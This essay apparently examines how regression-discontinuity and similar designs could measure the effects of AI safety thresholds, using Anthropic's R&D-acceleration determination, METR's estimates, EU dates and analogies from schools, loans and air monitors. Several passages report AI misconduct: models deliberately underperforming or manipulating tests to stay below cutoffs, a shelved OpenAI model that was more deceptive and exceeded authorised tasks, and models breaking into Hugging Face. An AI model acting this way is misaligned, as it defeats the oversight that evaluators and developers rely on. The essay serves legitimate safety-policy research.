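In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to a model for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4. In its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company called the step precautionary and provisional. It had not determined that Opus 4 had passed the relevant weapons threshold, but could no longer clearly rule this out.

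That was consistent with the policy in force. Anthropic had to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, and if it couldn't, it would act as though the model had crossed. In terms of a score, the rule was roughly

apply the safeguard if estimated capability + margin of error ≥ threshold

On the invented test of 400 tasks, with a threshold of 50 per cent and a margin of two standard errors, the safeguard would start at a score of about 45 per cent. With 1,600 tasks the margin would halve and the safeguard would start at about 47.5 per cent. A model that scored 46 per cent would trigger the safeguard on the short test but not on the long one.

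If the developer recorded both the score and the margin, a researcher could still use such a rule, with their sum as the running variable. For Opus 4, the margin was a matter of judgement. A developer also has a reason under this rule to test more when it expects reassuring results, so the amount of testing may depend on how dangerous the staff think the model is.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day as Opus 4, but under the weaker ASL-2 standard because Opus 4 was more capable. Without a common score and a cutoff, nobody can tell whether the two models were close enough to the threshold for a fair comparison.

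### The case of 1.97

Anthropic's threshold for research automation is at least partly numerical, since one way to meet it is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because of automation. The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

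The score is therefore a ratio, and it depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Suppose a capability index rose by 19 points in the past year and by an average of 10 points a year before that. The ratio is 1.9 if the baseline is that average, but about 1.6 if the baseline is the fastest earlier period, when the index rose by 12 points a year.

In August 2026, the public version of Anthropic's risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that its figures implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed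 that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

METR also made its own estimate for October, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Anthropic had published other estimates in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traces how the figure rose with newer models. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives METR's result with other developers' models included.

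| Estimate | Pace relative to baseline | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Private August report, METR's calculation | 1.97 | Zinner |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, late September | At least 1.5 | Mowshowitz |
| Claude Haiku system card | About 1.7 | Mowshowitz |
| METR's main benchmark analysis, October | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Brinsa |
| METR's alternative analyses of the same index | 1.1 to 2.9 | Brinsa |
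| METR's analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 | Bot Mutiny |

The interval belongs to the 1.9, not to the 1.97, which METR derived from different evidence. On a logarithmic scale it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 17 per cent. If errors are normal on that scale, an estimate of this quality would often land on the wrong side of 2:

| True pace | Chance that the estimate is on the wrong side of 2 |
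|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4% |
| 1.8 | 25% |
| 1.9 | 37% |
| 2.1 | 38% |
| 2.5 | 8% |

Anthropic never said which estimate would count. If it had promised to act whenever this one reached 2, the chance variation in the table would help a researcher, just as it did on the test of 400 tasks. But METR's alternatives run from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well, so an analyst who wanted a result on a particular side of 2 could have found a defensible way to get it. The rule for handling doubt matters just as much. Under the 2025 approach of assuming a crossing unless Anthropic could rule one out, an interval reaching up to 2.8 would have been enough to count as a crossing. At the same relative precision, so would any estimate above about 1.4.

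A speedup in researchers' work is easy to mistake for an equal speedup in AI progress. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, explains how this could be compatible with only a doubling of the pace of progress. In Anthropic's 81-fold example of a doubled pace, compute and algorithms each bring a threefold gain in a normal year. If compute still contributes only threefold, algorithms must contribute 27-fold, or three normal years' progress in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes for simplicity that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so tripling algorithmic progress with the same computing power takes 3², or nine times, the labour. A cutoff of 2 for progress would then correspond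 to about 9 for labour, and someone who compared the staff's figure of 12 with the cutoff of 2 would put the company far above the line.

### Meeting a threshold on expectation

METR's figures of 1.97 and 1.9 both fall just below 2, but they were only part of its evidence. According to Brinsa, most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, Zinner reports. About a week earlier, it had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, but called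 this assessment uncertain.

The policy allows this because it applies if Anthropic will "observe or expect" a doubling. Using forecasts seems right for safety. Suppose the pace of progress rises steadily from 1 to 3 times the baseline over a year. It passes 2 after six months, but the average over the past twelve months doesn't reach 2 until the end of the year, when the pace is already 3. A company that waited for the average would start its safeguards six months late.

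A researcher could also work with a company that recorded its forecast and acted whenever the forecast reached 2, because the forecast would then be the running variable. But forecasts for future models were among the material that Anthropic didn't let METR publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Cotra, who hadn't seen the redacted evidence, read the public assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about a written definition and can't be converted into a distance from a cutoff.

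The treatment's start date is also unclear. Besides central logs and outside review, Anthropic's plans at this threshold include ambitious research on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers, systematic tests of how its models behave, and internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than its bug bounty participants do. In the November filing, Anthropic wrote only that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. METR's staff had been working inside the company since August, so some outside scrutiny came before the determination and can't be an effect of it.

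A researcher who used 10 November as the treatment date would therefore date some safeguards too late and others perhaps too early. There was also only one company and one crossing, so even with a perfectly recorded score, there would have been no similar companies scoring just below 2 to compare with Anthropic.

### Teachers who grade their own students

Anthropic's evaluators, like those at other developers, mostly assess their own company's models. Similarly, New York's high school teachers for years graded their own schools' Regents exams, which students must pass to graduate. Dee, Dobbie, Jacob and Rockoff (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, found far too many scores at the pass marks and far too few just below them. They estimated that teachers had inflated about 40 per cent of the scores near the cutoffs.

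Teachers apparently inflated scores just to help students they knew. Bonuses and school ratings didn't seem to explain it. An inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of taking advanced courses by about 10 points, perhaps because stronger students who should have repeated the material moved on without learning it.

An ordinary RD study of passing would have compared students whose teachers helped them with students whose teachers didn't. Dee and colleagues instead got their estimates by comparing students in the affected range of scores before and after reforms that ended the manipulation. New York stopped schools from re-scoring exams that students had narrowly failed, and New York City moved grading away from students' own schools.

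AI evaluators have more discretion than the teachers did, and they can affect whether a model crosses the cutoff without changing any marks. If a model's true success rate on the invented test is 51 per cent, a developer who runs three fresh sets of 400 tasks and reports the lowest score raises the chance of staying below the 50 per cent cutoff from 34 to 72 per cent. The number of attempts matters even more. A model that solves each task 30 per cent of the time on one try will solve 51 per cent of tasks if it gets two independent tries at each. Allowing one try or two could be reasonable, so evaluators who hope to see a model released might choose the more convenient number without thinking of it as cheating.

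The density test from the previous section could reveal a shortage of models just above a tripwire, but it would need far more scores than any developer has. A complete log of test runs, including unreported ones, would be more useful.

An AI model may also underperform on purpose, which is rarely a problem with school exams. Anthropic warns in its policy that models may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing. If a model deliberately scores below the cutoff, it will enter the comparison group because it is deceptive, and changing the grader would not fix this.

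### Why loan covenants work better

A loan covenant is a borrower's promise to keep some financial figure above or below a stated number. It might require a current ratio, meaning short-term assets divided by short-term debts, of at least 1.25. A company with $100 million of short-term debts complies if it has $125 million of short-term assets and is in breach if it has $124 million. A breach lets the lender demand early repayment. Lenders usually use the threat of doing so to gain more say over how managers run the company.

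Chava and Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, used an RD design to study these breaches. They found that after a breach, quarterly investment fell by about 1 per cent of a company's capital, or roughly 13 per cent of the level of investment before the breach. The fall was concentrated among companies whose lenders had more reason to worry about managers' decisions or knew less about the business.

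A loan covenant, like an AI tripwire, uses a measurement to trigger a restriction. The covenant's measurement is much better for research because the loan contract fixes both the cutoff and the method of calculation, and the company reports its accounts every quarter whether or not it is close to a breach. Managers can manipulate the figures, but auditors check the annual accounts and misreporting can be a crime.

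Thousands of borrowers also have contracts with different cutoffs. If one company's limit is 1.25 and another's is 1.5, a jump in outcomes at both limits is unlikely to come from an unrelated law. A developer's tripwire is a single threshold that only a few of its own models ever approach.

Perhaps the biggest difference between loan covenants and AI tripwires is who acts on the result. When a borrower breaches a covenant, the lender gains a legal right to act and has a reason to use that right, because it wants its money back. With a tripwire, the developer that ran the test usually also interprets the score, decides how to respond and pays for the response, so it can decide for itself whether the model has crossed the tripwire.

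Covenants are also imperfect experiments, because lenders can waive a breach or demand different things from different companies. Chava and Roberts therefore estimated the effect of shifting control to lenders, not the effect of any particular demand. A similar AI study would measure the effect of giving outsiders power over a developer, which might be more interesting than the effect of adding one more filter.

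### When the same developer crosses repeatedly

A developer may face the same tripwire with every model, just as a borrower faces the same covenant every quarter. This complicates the analysis, because a safeguard adopted after one model crosses can change the scores of later models. If a developer responds to a crossing by removing dangerous biology papers from its training data, its next model will probably know less about the subject and be less likely to cross.

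*Non-parametric Causal Inference in Dynamic Thresholding Designs* (Ghosh and Wager, 2025) uses health checks in Japan to illustrate the problem. Doctors diagnose people as pre-diabetic if their fasting blood sugar reaches 110 mg/dL, and recommend lifestyle changes. If the changes work, fewer of those patients get the same diagnosis a year later. Comparing the later health of people on either side of the cutoff then mixes the effect of the first diagnosis with the effect of fewer diagnoses afterwards.

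In the invented AI example below, each developer trains two models. A safeguard prevents six incidents per million users on any model that has it. Developers whose first model fell just short of the cutoff have a 70 per cent chance of having to safeguard their second model, compared with 40 per cent for those whose first model just crossed it.

| Expected value per developer | First model just below | First model just above | Jump |
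|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on first model | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Safeguards on second model | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Total safeguards | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Incidents prevented, first model | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Incidents prevented, second model | 4.2 | 2.4 | −1.8 |
| Total incidents prevented | 4.2 | 8.4 | 4.2 |

A researcher who looked only at the second models would find 1.8 more incidents where the first model had a safeguard, and might conclude that its benefits wear off and then reverse. Adding up the incidents prevented across both models gives 4.2, which still understates the effect of one safeguard. Dividing by the jump in the number of safeguards gives the correct effect, 4.2 / 0.7 = 6 incidents prevented per safeguard.

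This is the idea behind Ghosh and Wager's estimator. They ask what would happen if the cutoff moved slightly:

effect per treatment = change in total outcomes / change in total treatments

Both totals include later periods, which the researcher can discount. If each case faces the cutoff only once, this is the ordinary RD effect. For example, if lowering the cutoff gives ten more models a safeguard, total outcomes change by ten times the effect at the cutoff, and dividing by ten recovers that effect. Ghosh and Wager show that data from a single cutoff are enough even when cases face it repeatedly. The researcher uses every occasion when a score was close to the cutoff, fits lines on each side, and estimates the jump in current and future outcomes and the jump in current and future treatments.

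The method requires treatment to follow the current score every time. It also assumes that each score contains some randomness that the case's history doesn't predict, and that the histories of different cases are independent. A difficult test probably supplies the randomness, but the other two requirements fit AI developers badly. A company that has built central logging or better network security is unlikely to remove it because its next model scores lower, and developers learn from one another's models and safeguards. Ghosh and Wager tested their method on simulated data from glucose monitors, where a researcher can generate as many patients as necessary. With only a handful of developers, the method is mainly useful as a warning against interpreting a later rise in incidents as a failure of the safeguard.

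### One shelved model

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, cited the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

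This is good evidence that test results can stop a release at a leading developer. Someone might start at even odds that OpenAI's tests constrain its releases. If a public shelving of this kind had a 50 per cent chance of happening in a year if they do, and a 10 per cent chance if they don't, the event would move that person to odds of 5 to 1, or about 83 per cent. The numbers are debatable, but a single case can change someone's mind about whether test results ever stop a release.

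We can't tell how much harm the decision prevented, because nobody knows what users would have done with GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI published no cutoff or comparable scores for models that narrowly passed. Deception and unauthorised actions also fall outside the capability categories in the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so the decision isn't evidence of whether the framework's published thresholds work.

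The standard may also have changed. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI attributed slower releases to stricter requirements. GPT-6.1 Astra might have failed a test that earlier models would also have failed if they had taken it. To find out, a researcher would need to run the same alignment tests on those earlier models.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If it is more honest than GPT-6.1, one possible reason is that shelving GPT-6.1 gave the company time and a motive to fix the problem. But OpenAI might have made the same improvements even if it had released GPT-6.1. A study could begin to separate these explanations if OpenAI disclosed the results for every model it considered releasing, the standard in force at the time, and what it changed after each failure.

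## Using scheduled dates, alone or with a threshold

Unlike compute figures and evaluation scores, dates are usually public. Anyone can look up when a law took effect and when a model came out, which makes dates the easiest triggers to study. These are the main ones:

| Date | What begins | Who it affects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models | Models released in the EU from that day |
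| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 53 | Frontier developers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce the EU duties | Providers of general-purpose models |
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers |
| 2 August 2027 | EU duties for older general-purpose models | Models released in the EU before 2 August 2025 |
| Every three to six months | A new Anthropic Risk Report | Anthropic's models |

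The EU's 2026 amendments kept the first two dates but postponed the rules for high-risk systems, in some cases to August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The timeline doesn't include the 2027 deadline for older models, which comes from the original Act, so a researcher who wants to use that deadline should check the amended text first.

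### Comparing before and after a date

In a regression discontinuity in time, the running variable is the date and the cutoff is the day the rule starts. The researcher fits one line to the outcomes before that day and another to the outcomes after it, then measures the gap between the lines on that day. In *Regression Discontinuity in Time*, Hausman and Rapson (2018) examined how economists use this design, especially in environmental and energy research, and found several ways it is weaker than an ordinary regression discontinuity.

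The main weakness is that the same date applies to everyone. No model released in the EU on 3 August 2025 was exempt from the new duties, so the comparison models must all come from earlier. A larger sample lets the researcher use a narrower window in an ordinary RD, but with a single date the researcher can usually enlarge the sample only by including models released further from that date. If developers release five suitable models a month, a sample of 60 has to cover a year, with six months on each side of the date.

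AI changes a lot in that time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon of AI models doubles about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. At that pace, the time horizon grows 3.2-fold in six months and tenfold in a year. Progress was slower when the EU duties began. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time that year at about 135 days, which is still a 2.6-fold increase in six months.

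Suppose the rate of harmful answers rises by 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in time horizon, and a safeguard that starts on the scheduled date lowers it by 6 points. If the comparison covers the six months before and after the date, the average model after it is six months newer than the average model before it. Its time horizon is 3.2 times as long, which adds 5 points. A before-and-after comparison would therefore show a fall of only 1 point.

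Fitted lines solve this problem if the trend is straight, but it may not be. According to Mowshowitz's summary of METR's assessment of Anthropic, capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. Suppose harmful answers therefore rose by 1 point a month until October 2025 and by 2 points a month afterwards, and neither the EU's duties nor California's had any effect. An RD at 2 August 2025 would find a fall of about 0.9 points, because the line fitted to the later models is too steep and starts too low. An RD at 1 January 2026 would find a rise of about 0.8 points. The EU's law would seem to have reduced harmful answers and California's to have increased them, only because the acceleration came between the two dates.

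Developers also know these dates in advance. Suppose the share of models with some safeguard rises from 20 to 70 per cent in the year before a deadline, as companies prepare, and then to 80 per cent on the day. The jump at the deadline is only 10 points, although the law may have caused most of the 60-point increase. The jump also excludes later effects. A model released the week after a deadline began training months earlier, so its developer could still add a filter or write a report, but probably couldn't change the training data. Hausman and Rapson warn in general that the effect just after a date can differ from the long-run effect.

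Other events in the same weeks can also affect developers' behavior. Texas's AI law took effect on the same day as SB 53. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) describes several powers the Commission gained at once in August 2026, including the power to inspect models and restrict access to them. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. If developers became more careful that August, they may have been reacting to the break-in.

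### Did developers hurry to beat August 2025?

The EU's transition period allows a better comparison. Until August 2027, a model released in the EU on 1 August 2025 is exempt from duties that already apply to a model released on 3 August 2025. A researcher could test both models on the same day in early 2027, using the same requests. The release date would be the running variable, but changes in testing methods and recent news would affect both models equally. This resembles studies of school starting age, which compare children born just before and just after a cutoff date.

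The comparison isn't fair if developers rushed out their riskier models to gain the extra two years. Developers choose release dates even more freely than training compute, so this could easily have happened. But a few prominent cases suggest that beating the deadline wasn't a priority for the leading companies. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025 and GPT-5 on 7 August, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August. These releases all missed the deadline by less than a week, and at least one of the companies could probably have released a few days earlier if the duties had worried it much. The companies had little reason to hurry, because the Commission couldn't fine anyone for another year.

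Smaller developers may have behaved differently, which a researcher could check by counting releases. Hausman and Rapson point out that density tests usually make no sense when the running variable is time, because there are always as many days just before a date as just after it. Model releases can bunch on one side of a date, but even a lopsided count may be weak evidence of this. If 12 suitable models came out in the four weeks before the deadline and 6 in the four weeks after, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 24 per cent of the time. The researcher would also need to compare the same weeks in other years, since developers may avoid releasing models in the August holidays.

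Even if companies don't rush releases, shared safeguards are a problem for this design. A company that sets up a process for its new models may well apply it to older ones, and then both models in the comparison get the same treatment.

### The jump at 10²⁵ before and after the duties began

Combining a date with a threshold works better than using either alone. This design is called a difference in discontinuities, and its best-known example is *Do Fiscal Rules Matter?* (2016), by Grembi, Nannicini and Troiano. In 2001 Italy relaxed its limits on municipal deficits for towns with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants. Mayors' salaries also changed at 5,000, so an ordinary regression discontinuity would have mixed the effects of the two policies. Because the salary rule was older, Grembi and colleagues could remove its effect by subtracting the jump in deficits at 5,000 inhabitants before 2001 from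 the jump afterward. They found that towns freed from the limits ran larger deficits and charged lower taxes.

effect = jump at the cutoff after the date − jump at the cutoff before the date

For AI, the cutoff would be the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the date would be 2 August 2025. In this invented example, the outcome is again the percentage of dangerous requests that models answer harmfully, and each figure is the value of a fitted line at the cutoff.

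| Models released | Just below 10²⁵ | Just above 10²⁵ | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2 August 2025 | 30 | 33 | +3 |
| From 2 August 2025 | 28 | 25 | −3 |

The estimated effect is −3 − 3 = −6 percentage points. An RD using only the newer models would give −3. A before-and-after comparison of the models just above the line would give −8, because harmful answers also fell by 2 points among models the duties didn't cover.

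The jump of +3 before the duties began could reflect Epoch AI's search methods, if the smaller models it lists tend to come from more careful developers. If Epoch used the same methods in both periods, the subtraction removes this bias. Unlike a comparison based on a date alone, it also removes the effect of anything that affects all models near the threshold equally, such as better training methods or a frightening incident.

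The extra assumption is that the jump would have stayed the same size without the duties. Picchetti, Pinto and Shinoki (2024) set this out formally in *Difference-in-Discontinuities*, along with the usual conditions that nothing else changes abruptly at the cutoff and that nobody manipulates which side they are on. Suppose the jump would have grown from +3 to +5 without the duties, and their true effect is −6. The researcher would see a jump of −1 after the date and estimate the effect as −1 − 3 = −4.

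The assumption is most likely to fail because of sorting. Developers gained little by staying below the threshold until the duties were close. If avoidance increased around August 2025, the mix of developers on each side changed at the same time as the rules. Early compliance is also a problem, because if developers above the threshold had already adopted the safeguards in early 2025, the earlier jump includes part of the effect, and the researcher subtracts it by mistake.

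With data from several earlier periods, a researcher can check whether the jump was stable. *Correcting invalid regression discontinuity designs with multiple time period data* (2024) develops a general framework for using such data to correct the bias, and applies it to the debts of Italian municipalities. If the jump was +1, +2 and +3 in the last three half-years before the duties began, a researcher might expect +4 in the next one. The estimated effect in the example would be −7 instead of −6. Picchetti and colleagues offer a way to report the uncertainty as a range. If the jump could have drifted by up to 2 points in either direction, the effect lies between −8 and −4, before allowing for sampling error. They also reanalysed the Italian data and found that most of the original conclusions held.

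If crossing the line makes a safeguard more common but not universal, the researcher scales up the estimate as in an ordinary fuzzy RD. *Fuzzy Difference-in-Discontinuities* (2018) shows when this is valid and applies the method to the Affordable Care Act, the US health-insurance law. Suppose a safeguard was equally common on both sides of 10²⁵ before the duties began, but is 40 percentage points more common above the line afterwards. If the jump in harmful answers changes by −2.4 points, the estimated effect of the safeguard is −2.4 / 0.4 = −6 points.

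The estimate is less precise because the researcher now needs four fitted heights instead of two. With 60 models in each period, the standard error rises from 0.52 to 0.73 standard deviations of the outcome, and the smallest effect the study could reliably detect rises from 1.4 to 2.0. With 60 models in total, the smallest detectable effect is 2.9. Only a handful of models were released near the threshold before the duties began. A better search might find a few more, but no new ones can be added to that period.

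Picchetti and colleagues designed their estimator mainly for data in which each case appears twice, as Italian towns do. New AI models can't be tested before the rule, but older ones can be tested before and after it, and their results could change because developers can add filters or monitoring after release. A researcher could test older models above and below 10²⁵ in spring 2027, before their deadline, and again that autumn. If a model's two results have a correlation of 0.8, the smallest detectable effect with 60 models falls to about 0.9 standard deviations. This looks like the most promising use of the EU's dates, and there is still time to prepare for it. But developers will have withdrawn many of those models by 2027, and they can't add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded.

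Researchers could also use the enforcement date, 2 August 2026, to estimate the effect of enforcement. They could compare the jump at 10²⁵ when the duties applied without fines with the jump after fines were added. Because the duties applied both before and after that date, a change in the jump would be mostly an effect of enforcement.

### Clean air on the days that count

Review dates create a different problem, because the measurement follows a schedule. Under the US Clean Air Act, many air-quality monitors run only one day in six, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the calendar in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), Eric Zou used satellite images to examine air quality on the other five days.

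Monitors on a six-day cycle run once on each day of the week every 42 days. Neither the working week nor the weather should make monitored days cleaner. Yet Zou found that particle pollution was about 1.6 per cent lower on those days, and the gap was larger when a city was in danger of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local officials helped to reduce pollution.

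Anthropic's risk reports have a similar schedule. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, each report describes the company's models and safeguards on a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic picks both dates. Suppose its monitoring covers 95 per cent of what AI agents do inside the company in the week of the coverage date, and 80 per cent in the other twelve weeks of the quarter. The report would give 95 per cent, but the average for the quarter would be about 81 per cent.

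There is no evidence that Anthropic does this, and some safeguards would be hard to improve for a week, such as network security, which takes months to build. Monitoring, staff attention and agents' permissions are easier to change temporarily. The timing of a new model's internal use is also easier to change. If Anthropic starts using a model the day after a coverage date, the next regular report may not appear for about seven months.

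The policy closes part of this gap. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, and each report must discuss noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous report, including temporary ones. But Anthropic decides which risks are significant and which departures are noteworthy. Zou could detect the extra pollution only because satellites kept measuring it when the monitors were off. An AI researcher would similarly need logs from the whole quarter, or evaluators inside the company between reviews. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Reviewers could also choose a coverage date at random and announce it only after it has passed.

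### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country until 28 April. This gave one early AI study a much better date to work with, because hardly anyone had expected the block and the rest of Europe kept its access. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used activity on the code-sharing site GitHub to compare programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries.

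They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the unaffected countries from the change in Italy. If output fell by 12 per cent in Italy and by 2 per cent in the other countries, the estimated effect would be −10 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effects of trends and events that Italy shared with the other countries.

In the first version of the study, from 2023, Kreitmeir and Raschky used hourly data on more than 8,000 programmers and found that Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Searches for tools that get around internet blocks rose at the same time, so many people probably regained access. A later version used daily data on more than 36,000 programmers and found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive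 at routine tasks.

A surprise date and a good comparison group therefore weren't enough to establish even the direction of the average effect, which still depended on the programmers and outcomes chosen. The study also measured what people lost when a tool disappeared, which provides little evidence about whether the ban protected anyone's data.

An AI safety study will rarely have a comparison group as good as Italy's neighbours. Developers usually sell the same model everywhere, so a safeguard that one country requires may reach users in all the others. The EU's duties would then reduce harm in the United States as well, and subtracting the American change from the European one would hide the effect.

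### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

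Anthropic's pretraining delay is a poor natural experiment. The company had not said beforehand what would trigger a delay, and it announced the decision only after making it. At the same time, it moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). If the next model turns out to be safer, the reason could be the extra staff, the extra weeks or both.

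November was an unusual month for Anthropic in other ways. METR published its assessment of research automation on 5 November, and Anthropic declared five days later that it had met its own threshold. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company's shares began trading on 19 November, after the largest initial public offering on record raised $81 billion. New shareholders and closer public scrutiny could also change how carefully a company works.

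A researcher would struggle to measure how much the delay slowed Anthropic down. In December Kaplan published the company's trend in pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training makes it a useful assistant. The researcher could extend that trend and see how late the next model is. But if models typically arrive up to two months before or after the trend predicts, a single model that is six weeks late is within the normal range. Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect improvements from the later stages of training, which Anthropic can keep working on during the delay.

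So far, the only estimates of the effect come from a model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives results from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's latest model themselves to study waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new AI model for research on making future models more capable.

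| Measure | Milestone | Modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

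The figure of 2 to 3 days is small because research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. The estimates for the 14-day wait assume that Anthropic maintains the wait throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development. Nobody has observed any of these effects. The two sources don't confirm each other, because both depend on the AI Futures Project's assumptions.

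### The 14-day wait

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Anthropic's promise that, for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at improving future models' capabilities. Häggström finds this hopelessly inadequate. Even if each of the next six generations of models brought a wait, and all progress stopped during it, the total delay would be 84 days.

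Unlike the delay, the wait is a threshold-triggered commitment with a clear number. Every model that advances the frontier gets the same 14 days. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would adopt the wait "as an experiment", but the announcement describes no control group, so the wait is an experiment only in the sense of a trial run.

Two comparisons are still possible. The first compares the last days of the wait with the first days after it. The running variable is the number of days since training ended, and the cutoff is 14. The outcome might be the number of experiments the capabilities teams complete each day. Because the count restarts with each new model, the cutoff falls on different calendar dates, and a single news event couldn't explain a jump that appeared every time.

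But the staff know when the wait ends. Suppose they normally run 10 experiments a day, but put off 2 a day until they can use the new model, then catch up over the next two weeks. The count would rise from 8 a day to 12 even if the new model were no better at research than the old one. A researcher would have to follow the teams until the backlog had cleared, and by then other things would have changed.

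The other comparison is between teams. Under the promise, safety researchers can still use the new model on the first day. Suppose they complete 12 tasks a week both during the wait and after it, while capabilities researchers go from 9 to 11. The difference-in-differences estimate is (11 − 9) − (12 − 12) = 2 tasks a week. This estimate requires the two kinds of work to benefit equally from a new model, which is uncertain, and Anthropic has just moved many people from one to the other. It also requires a firm line between them, but some work, such as finding a better way to detect errors in training code, helps both.

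Either comparison would need Anthropic's internal data. The company has already proposed some suitable measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Daily figures for the four weeks around each cutoff would be enough to start with. They would also test an assumption behind the modelled delays, that researchers lose little by continuing with the previous model while they wait.

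None of this would show whether the wait makes anyone safer. To estimate that, Anthropic would need to record when its testers find each serious problem in a new model. Suppose they eventually find 20 problems, 12 of them during the first 14 days. The wait would have kept the model out of capabilities research while those 12 were still unknown, but the other eight would be found too late for it to help. The wait would have prevented harm from at most those 12 problems, since some of them might not have caused any in two weeks of research.

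## Using a threshold as an instrument for one safety measure

A developer deciding whether to hire outside testers needs to know the effect of outside testing, which may differ from the effect of the whole rule. Comparing outcomes on either side of a threshold rarely measures the effect of testing directly, because crossing the threshold only makes testing more likely. An instrumental variable (IV) design estimates this effect using only the differences in testing that the threshold causes.

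Suppose a duty to evaluate models begins at 10²⁵ FLOP, and developers can do the work themselves or hire outsiders. The share of models that outsiders test rises from 30 per cent just below the threshold to 70 per cent just above it. The share of misuse attempts that succeed falls from 30 to 24 per cent. As in a fuzzy RD,

effect of outside testing = change in successful misuse / change in share tested = −0.06 / 0.40 = −0.15

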